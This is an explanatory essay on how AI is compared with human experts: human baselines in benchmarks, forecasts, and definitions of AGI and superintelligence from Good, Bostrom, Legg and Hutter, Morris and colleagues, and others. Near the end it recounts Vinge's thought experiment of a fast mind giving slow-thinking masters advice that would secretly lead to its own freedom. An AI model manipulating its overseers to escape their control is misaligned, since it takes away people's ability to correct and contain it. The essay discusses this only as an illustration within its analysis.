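# Matching the best human experts and exceeding human performance in AI forecasts

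## What it means to match the best experts and to exceed every human

Expert level and superhuman performance are two standards researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) with people. A system is at expert level on a task when it performs as well as the best human experts but no better, and superhuman when it performs better than any human. Both terms describe depth, which is how good a system is at a task compared with people. Depth is separate from breadth, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. For example, a chess program that can beat every grandmaster may be useless for anything else.

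Most forecasts concern systems that are both highly capable and general. Writers usually call a system at human level across most cognitive tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI), and one far better than humans at virtually all of them artificial superintelligence (ASI), although they disagree about where each begins. A prediction that AI will "reach human level" by a certain year can therefore mean that machines will match an average adult or the best specialists, and some readers will take it to mean that machines will outperform everyone. These events could be years apart.

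### Models, training and copies

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, and training is the process that sets those numbers. Language models start by learning to imitate text that people wrote. A training program has the model predict what comes next in a piece of text, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. After enough adjustments, the model can continue a legal brief or a physics solution much as its author might have.

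Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores instead of examples. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to supply a good solution as long as the checker can recognise one. Programming and mathematics are natural targets because a computer can check the answers, as Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Choosing a new research direction is much harder to train this way because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

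A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of it at once. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that memory can be copied too, so a new copy can start with everything an older one has learned on the job. More computing power can also make each copy work faster. Human experts can't be copied or sped up in these ways, and a second surgeon takes as long to educate as the first.

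### One engineer, then a thousand fast ones

Suppose a system answers every question about bridge design exactly as the best living bridge engineer would, with the same mistakes. One copy running at human pace would be equivalent to one more excellent engineer. The system is at expert level, but by construction it is not superhuman on any question.

If 1,000 copies each work at 50 times human pace, they do 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 engineer-days of work in one working day. At 250 working days a year, that is 200 years of the engineer's labour, or five forty-year careers. Each answer is still the one the engineer would have given, but no person could produce the day's whole output.

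The number of copies and their pace help in different ways. A thousand copies at ordinary pace can inspect a thousand bridges at once, but if each step of a design depends on the one before, they take as long to finish it as the engineer would alone. A single fast copy can finish in a day what would take the engineer ten working weeks, which hiring more engineers could not achieve. The evaluation nonprofit METR uses a similar distinction to measure task length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system is a single long task, because each fix exposes the next problem.

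The copies also share the engineer's blind spots, so a thousand different engineers might catch a mistake that the copies would all make. The example doesn't settle whether the copies, with two centuries of thought a day, could eventually get further than the engineer ever would. It also leaves out practical delays, such as waiting for concrete to set.

### What a claim of "human-level" leaves open

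Real systems are much harder to place than the imaginary one. Researchers usually compare a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers, with a human baseline, the score that people get on those tasks. "Human-level" then tends to mean that the model's score has reached the baseline. How informative this is depends on how the researchers obtained the baseline, including whom they tested. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, criticises definitions based on outperforming humans because they leave "human" unspecified, so a claimant can succeed by quietly picking a favourable group.

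*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then giving the AI system a percentile, meaning the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing machines with people on general faculties such as memory and reasoning, but it would be a poor test of expert level in a profession. Fewer than one adult in a hundred has ever designed a bridge, so an average engineer would outscore 99 per cent of the sample on bridge design.

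The superhuman threshold is even harder to test. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The top score belongs to one person, and a different sample might have included someone better. Strictly speaking, no sample can show that a system beats everyone. This matters a lot when the system's margin is small, but hardly at all when it is as large as it is in chess.

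Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that many baselines come from people who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. They propose replacing single averages with a logarithmic scale tied to the world's population. In base ten, a question that one person in 1,000 could answer sits at level 3, and one that only one in 10,000 could answer sits at level 4. This spreads out the top of the human range, which percentiles compress. They use a language model to extrapolate from the people tested to the whole world. They checked the method by predicting full-sample results from subgroups of test-takers, which is reassuring but doesn't test whether the extrapolation holds for the world's population.

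A percentile can mislead readers about typical performance even when the people in the comparison are well chosen. *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested models on programming contests that rate human competitors. OpenAI's o4-mini-high earned a rating in the top 11.8 per cent. Humans with similar ratings reached a performance of 1600 or more on 56.2 per cent of problems, but the model did so on only 32.5 per cent, about as often as much weaker competitors. It made up the difference with occasional excellent results.

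How AI compares with experts also depends on the choice of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November 2026, which vary widely within AI research. AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, yet they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models. Benchmarks also favour self-contained tasks. METR uses such tasks to compare models with skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average, but these professionals arrive without background knowledge of the project, so they are closer to new hires than to experienced staff. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that a machine with a good exam score will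 not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score could do.

Researchers often fail to report how much time human participants had. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports from a toolkit for testing models that handle images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires reports to give at least the time and resources available to participants. For full credit, a report must also describe their incentives and how long they actually spent on a typical question. These details matter because a model will look better than it is when compared with people who were rushed and unmotivated.

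Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to be compared using the same tools, but better tools make people more capable, so the human standard rises as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which humans could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of what AI developers call research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Twenty-four experts worked on eight research problems, with at least two people on each. Humans and models had the same limits of 40 hours on one specialised chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The same AI coder carried out everyone's experiments, but the humans had no AI help in designing the experiments or interpreting the results. The baseline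 was the best human attempt on each problem.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that baseline (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. This is good evidence that the model outperformed strong researchers on these problems. It is weaker evidence of superhuman taste, because the best of roughly three recruits is unlikely to be the best person alive, and the problems had quick, checkable feedback. The answer also depends on how performance is measured. The leading models' advantage had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025 when measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the final score alone.

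### Where AI stands, and how to read a forecast

In December 2026 the leading models are superhuman on some tasks, including some mathematical problems that no one who tried had been able to solve. On other tasks they are weaker than ordinary people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that frontier models still sometimes fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture. The models are also weak at open-ended judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

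Forecasts usually give a median and a range. The forecaster thinks the true value is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and the range shows how unsure the forecaster is. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the length of software task that the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40, which means Cotra saw a one-in-five chance of a result below 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of one above 40.

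The best model at the time managed about five hours. By early March a newer one had an estimated 12, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the benchmark contained few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The range matters for forecasts of dates too, since a median of 2030 with a range of two years means something different from the same median with a range of thirty. The median also means very little until the forecaster has specified the event.

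Which threshold matters depends on the task. Enough copies of an expert-level system could inspect every bridge in a country within a month. A structure that no engineer knows how to build might require a superhuman system, or it might only require a few centuries of expert work done in a week. If fast expert work is often enough for such problems, much of what people expect from superintelligence could come from systems that never give a better answer than the best human would.

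## How definitions of AGI and superintelligence separate breadth from depth

Writers were describing machines that outdo people at everything long before the terms AGI and ASI existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) imagined one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This description sets the breadth at all intellectual activities. It also requires a depth well beyond that of the cleverest individual, so a machine that only equalled the best human experts would not qualify.

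Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Starting this process would take much less than his definition requires. A machine that was superhuman at designing machines but bad at poetry could do it, and perhaps so could a large number of machines that designed exactly as well as the best engineers.

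In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of his definitions of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

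In the better-known wording, from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) still uses this wording. A superintelligence may exceed humans by being faster, more numerous or simply better at thinking.

"Greatly exceeds" is a condition on depth. It rules out a system that only matches people or beats them narrowly, though it doesn't specify the margin. The breadth condition, "virtually all domains", excludes a chess program, however strong, but allows a few domains in which the system is no better than people. Some allowance is necessary because nobody can beat a player who makes no mistakes at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky's 2016 reference article *Superintelligent* deals with this by requiring a superintelligence to be,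 in every cognitive domain, either far better than all humans or impossible to improve on.

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify whether "humans" means typical people or the best ones. In a critical lecture at Gresham College, Yorick Wilks (2019) quoted another wording from the book that uses "the best current human minds" as the comparison, and noted that Bostrom concedes this wording is vague. That version also requires less breadth, since it mentions only "many very general cognitive domains".

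Yudkowsky divides depth more finely. A par-human system performs about as well as most humans, a weakly superhuman one beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time, and a strongly superhuman one beats everyone by a significant margin. A system exactly as good as the best human falls between par-human and weakly superhuman, because it does better than most people but would beat the best person only about half the time.

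These authors all write as if being "smarter" were one thing. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 forum essay, argues that Bostrom's book switches between three ideas of intelligence: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. Which idea is used matters for the intelligence explosion. If intelligence is a single quantity, a machine with more of it might use its lead to get still more. If it is a bundle of separate abilities, a machine could be ahead of people on some and behind on others, and there would be no single quantity to increase. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. That seems right, but each ability might need its own kind of improvement, and progress on one would not guarantee progress on the rest.

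### A scale with no human mark

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), the best-known attempt to turn intelligence into a single quantity, defines it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with, such as a game of chess. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible, and Legg and Hutter cap the total in any environment at 1.

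Their formula for an agent's universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, a number between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum Σ covers every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, so Υ is a weighted total of the agent's performance across them.

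Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Real environments take many bits to describe, but as a small example, an environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one has a total of about 0.001. A mediocre learner that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one has a total of 0.0625, which is 64 times as much.

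Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. An agent has to guess an environment's rules from experience, and many guesses will fit. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58. 10 counts as the right answer on intelligence tests, and Legg and Hutter want agents that make the simpler guess to do better on their measure too, at least on average.

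Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty, because Occam's razor concerns how simple an explanation is, not how hard it is to do well. A complex environment can be very easy, since it could have intricate rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure because it excels in one environment with a small weight and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well in the past. They note that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The formula combines breadth and depth in one number, but a task can never add more than its weight to a system's score, so no amount of skill at chess makes up for being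 unable to do anything else.

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't refer to human performance. Its scale runs from agents that act at random up to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward and that no computer could run. Humans are somewhere in between, but Legg and Hutter didn't know where. They expected humans to do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought it possible that some machine learning programs would score about as well. A system that improved steadily on this scale would pass the average person and then the best one, but its score alone wouldn't show when.

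Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to derive a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that this is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, which is a more basic objection. Without Occam's razor, there is much less reason to choose these weights over others, and other weights can reverse the ranking. In the example above, the specialist would score higher if the complex environment counted as much as the simple one.

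### The grid in *Levels of AGI*

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), written by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, separates breadth from depth. Its grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, with rows for levels of performance. The examples below are the paper's own, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
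|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No AI involved | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, Watson, detectors of toxic comments, language models on some tasks | None yet |
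| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids judging specialist skills against a representative sample of adults.

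Morris and colleagues place chess programs in two rows. They class Deep Blue as Virtuoso, even though it beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, and the modern engine Stockfish as Superhuman. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also Superhuman because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. All three systems are narrow, so their results don't show how far AI has progressed down the general column.

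Morris and colleagues define a general system's level as the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. They don't set an exact proportion, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. Physical tasks are optional, but the system must have some skills for managing its own work, such as learning new tasks and asking for help when it needs it.

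"Levels of AGI" rated leading language models, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. It therefore rated them Emerging overall. The mathematics rating is now badly out of date, but Superhuman results in mathematics alone wouldn't make a model Superhuman overall, because the overall rating depends on performance across most tasks.

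Virtuoso starts at the 99th percentile, and the next level, Superhuman, requires outperforming everyone. A system exactly as good as the best human therefore has no level of its own and counts as Virtuoso. In a profession with a million members, one Virtuoso system might be worse than nearly 10,000 of them while another matched the very best. A forecast of "Virtuoso AGI by 2030" could mean that the forecaster expects machines to match the best mathematicians or only very good ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a separate milestone for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

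The name of the Expert row can also mislead. The row begins at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, so one in ten of them may still be better than an "Expert" system.

Morris and colleagues don't require a minimum margin over human performance at the top of their grid. A general system that was only slightly better than every human would count as ASI under their definition but would fall short of Bostrom's "greatly exceeds". They expect ASI to do things that people can't, and suggest these might include decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. None of the rows has a condition on speed or cost.

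The grid is useful for sorting other definitions of AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI because they could do so many kinds of task, and Morris and colleagues match this to the Emerging level. They think Competent best fits many existing definitions and Virtuoso best fits OpenAI's. METR's 2025 overview, *AGI*, uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complex projects that last months. Because definitions differ this much, two people who both expect AGI in 2028 can be expecting systems several levels apart.

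### From the median human to an entire research field

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, return to the idea of a continuum. They don't try to define AGI or ASI precisely, because universal intelligence has no natural thresholds. Instead, they want two rough markers far enough apart that the progress between them is worth studying.

Their AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with the Competent level in the earlier grid, but Competent means the median among people who have the skill. The median human can't design a bridge or perform surgery, so a machine that matched the median adult at every profession would be much less useful than one that matched the median professional.

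Their ASI is measured against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Such a group is roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI would reliably outperform it on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Bostrom had ruled out organisations as candidates for superintelligence in 1998, but this definition uses them as the benchmark.

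Under this definition, an ASI would have one year to improve on what ten thousand experts produced in a decade, or 100,000 person-years of work. A system clearly better than the best individual in every field would meet Good's definition, but it might still lose to the group.

The definition doesn't require any single copy to be superhuman, because Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances. Two thousand copies of the imaginary bridge engineer, each working at 50 times human pace, would also do 100,000 years of work in a year. But it's much less clear that they would produce a better bridge than ten thousand different engineers, who don't all share the same blind spots.

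### Why the human standard moves

Genewein and colleagues specify 2010 technology because better education and tools, including AI, raise the human standard. They want to exclude the extreme case in which people match an ASI by first building one, and they think ten years with 2010 technology would not be enough to build an ASI.

A fixed date has a drawback because many experts now work with AI, so a future system could beat the experts of 2010 while adding little to what experts can already do with their tools. For practical tests, Morris and colleagues lean toward a standard that changes with the tools people use. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would rather compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. A fixed standard makes forecasts easier to check later, but an employer choosing between a machine and a well-equipped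 expert will care about the changing one.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system ASI once a large group of humans could add virtually nothing to its performance. This bar would be higher, possibly much higher, because people might use AI to keep improving their own contribution well after machines had surpassed people working alone. They worried that readers would take this definition to mean that people had become obsolete. Even if people could add no useful thinking, they would still be needed to get results that humans find worthwhile. Genewein and colleagues kept the comparison with expert groups.

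Genewein and colleagues briefly discuss systems between the level of the median human and that of a research field. They suggest that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They don't explain why, but the reason seems to be breadth. No single person is a first-rate surgeon, tax lawyer and structural engineer, so a system with all of those skills would have greater breadth than any human, even if a specialist could equal it in each field. It might also solve problems that need several kinds of expertise at once, which people can only solve by working together.

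*Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's book, observes that the first machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them. Machines improve unevenly, so their strongest skills will have passed the human level long before their weakest reach it. Genewein and colleagues agree that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks. How long it takes to meet a definition of AGI depends heavily on whether the definition lets strong skills compensate for weak ones.

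### Educated adults and paid work

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, which are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 per cent of the total score, and a total of 100 per cent means AGI.

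"A Definition of AGI", published in October 2025, gave GPT-4 (2023) a score of 27 per cent and GPT-5 a score of 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Several generations of models have followed, so the scores for each ability are more informative than the totals. They show that a model can excel at schoolwork and still lack an ability that every healthy adult has, such as storing long-term memories.

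In this definition, breadth means a range of mental faculties, whereas in the OpenAI and METR definitions it means a range of jobs. The definition explicitly does not require "a superhuman aggregate" of everything that educated people collectively know, so a system could score 100 per cent without being able to design a bridge. The standard is still high, because full marks require high proficiency in all ten areas, which few graduates have.

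A tenth of the score is for speed, measured only on simple tasks such as reading a passage, doing arithmetic or reacting to a signal. The marks are capped, so a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets no extra credit.

A total score can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero for long-term storage would score 90 per cent, although Hendrycks and colleagues compare its condition to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten areas. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every area, which calls for a different kind of average. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give the same system 0.

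*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also concludes that uneven systems fail the educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole profile. According to the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues specify their comparison group precisely but don't make clear whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It doesn't specify whether the systems must outperform ordinary workers or the best ones. Morris and colleagues like economic value as a yardstick but think it misses abilities with no clear price, such as some kinds of creativity. They also warn against waiting for machines to take over the work in practice before calling them AGI, since legal or ethical objections could prevent a capable system from being used.

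Other economic definitions don't compare AI with people. METR's overview mentions one requiring $100 billion in profits and another requiring 10 per cent growth in world GDP. The related term "transformative AI" refers to AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Such thresholds are easier to check than "human-level", but they measure an AI's consequences rather than its abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

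They prefer to give economic effects a separate name. Their "Replacement AI" performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people, which makes human labour economically obsolete. The cost condition could delay this milestone considerably, because a machine that did an accountant's job perfectly for ten times an accountant's salary would not replace many accountants.

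### The case against human level as a reference point

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that comparing AI with human level is a mistake. They say people seem general only because they don't notice all the things they are bad at. For example, Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, is far better at chess than other people but far worse than programs that are not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, which are low.

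One proposed replacement for AGI is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Its proponents would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. A list of test tasks would never be complete, whereas researchers can measure learning speed on any new task.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these and handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could well be true. The disagreement is mostly about whether "general" should describe what a mind could learn with unlimited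 resources or what it can learn with those it has.

The paper also relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem applies when all problems count equally, and Legg and Hutter's measure gives more weight to simple environments, so some agents can do better than others overall. The practical version of the argument is stronger. With limited computing power, a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures than one that does nothing else. As Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, a system could get around this by sending each task to a specialist part, which the broader definitions allow.

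Their own definition still relies partly on a human standard. A system must be able to exceed humans at every human task, so human performance remains the minimum, though it is no longer the goal. The definition also doesn't specify which tasks outside the human range count as useful.

Definitions differ on how to classify a system that equals the best human expert in every field, works at human pace and never does better. Morris and colleagues would call it a Virtuoso AGI. Genewein and colleagues would place it well beyond AGI and arguably call it a form of superintelligence, but not an ASI. Good would not count it as ultraintelligent. It would meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter if "humans" means typical workers, but not if it means the best ones, and Bostrom's 2014 wording has the same ambiguity. Goldfeder and colleagues would ask whether it could learn to do better.

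| Definition | Breadth | Depth | Comparison group | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | All intellectual activities | Far better | The cleverest individual | None |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom's 2014 book) | Virtually all domains of interest | Greatly better | "Humans"; in another wording, the best current minds | None |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | All computable environments with capped rewards; simpler ones weigh more | A continuous score | None | None |
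| Competent, Expert and Virtuoso AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | 50th, 90th and 99th percentile | Adults with the relevant skill | None |
| ASI (Morris and colleagues) | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Better, by any margin | All humans | None |
| AGI (METR) | The vast majority of non-physical work, including months-long projects | Expert level | Human experts | None |
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal | The median human | None |
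| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Virtually all tasks | Reliably better | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with 2010 technology | About ten times faster, or more |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten cognitive abilities | Equal or better | A well-educated adult | Human speed on simple tasks |
| Replacement AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost all tasks, including physical ones | More effective | Human workers | Cheaper than people |
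| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Most economically valuable work | Better | Humans, not specified further | None |
| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Any human task, plus useful tasks beyond human ability | Able to learn to do better | Humans, not specified further | Speed of learning is the measure |

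## Speed, number and quality as different ways of exceeding human beings

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a system to greatly exceed human performance but does not specify how, so his 2014 book distinguishes three forms: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, reading-group notes on the chapter about these forms, compares them to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The notes add that number may not be a separate kind of improvement, since putting more minds on a problem mostly helps solve it faster or better.

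### What each form is good and bad at

A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a short reference entry based on Bostrom's book. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the book's figures that an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at 10,000 times human speed, and do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at a million times. The arithmetic works if the emulation never rests, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times equal about 900 years.

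As with the imaginary bridge engineer, speed helps most with steps that must be done in order, and much less when the mind has to wait for the physical world. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a teacup that takes 0.4 seconds to fall from a table would seem to fall for more than an hour. Bostrom says several hours, which is a little too high. He expects such a mind to prefer digital work, or to act through very small machines, because small limbs can move faster than large ones.

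EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines a collective superintelligence as one made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or group in a wide range of very general fields. Bostrom, who excluded companies and the scientific community in 1998, counts them as collective intelligences in his later book, but they still fall short of this standard.

A collective can improve by adding members or by organising them better. It does best on tasks that its members can divide up and do in parallel, but it loses time to communication. Large organisations also tend to think slowly. "Superintelligence 5" gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else would, but the company used its collective intelligence to design its procedures and incentives, perhaps over months or years.

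The same notes suggest that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. It doesn't need to divide the task or talk to colleagues. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups benefit from members with different knowledge and approaches, but according to the notes, a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This only works if the mind is capable of those approaches, and an engineer usually can't remove a blind spot by deciding to think differently.

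EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it isn't necessarily better or faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental capability with people who lack it. These comparisons are suggestive but provide no unit of measurement, so ten times the quality has no clear meaning, unlike ten times the speed or ten times the staff.

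The practical value of extra quality is uncertain too. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. A brilliant mind working at human speed would also be poorly suited to reading a million documents.

Bostrom argues that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. It is fairly easy to accept that a quality superintelligence could create the other two, since a system much more intelligent than any engineer could presumably design faster computers and run many copies of itself on them. Whether the other two could create a quality superintelligence depends on whether human-like minds could ever build one. Speeding up human researchers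 wouldn't help if they would never succeed, but if they would succeed in 5,000 years, a research community running 10,000 times faster might need only half a year of thinking, plus however long its experiments took.

### A dog's mind at high speed

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge drew a similar distinction two decades before Bostrom's book. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. He thought the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" for the masters that would also lead to freedom. Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity", though his example shows that such a mind could still be very hard to control.

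"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, and instead asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. The expected answer is no. The argument extends to people only if some possible minds are to humans as humans are to dogs. In that case, no amount of extra speed could give a person the insights of those minds.

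The claim about dogs is hard to dispute. A dog keeps no notes and can't explain to other dogs what it has worked out, so it would begin its thousandth year much as it began its second. People, by contrast, have gone from medieval astronomy to quantum mechanics in the past thousand years, with brains that have changed very little. This took a great many people and experiments, so it doesn't prove that one fast mind would have done as well. But it does suggest that dogs may lack something people have, perhaps language, that allows thought to accumulate. There may or may not be a further ability that people lack, and the analogy can't settle this because it assumes that there is.

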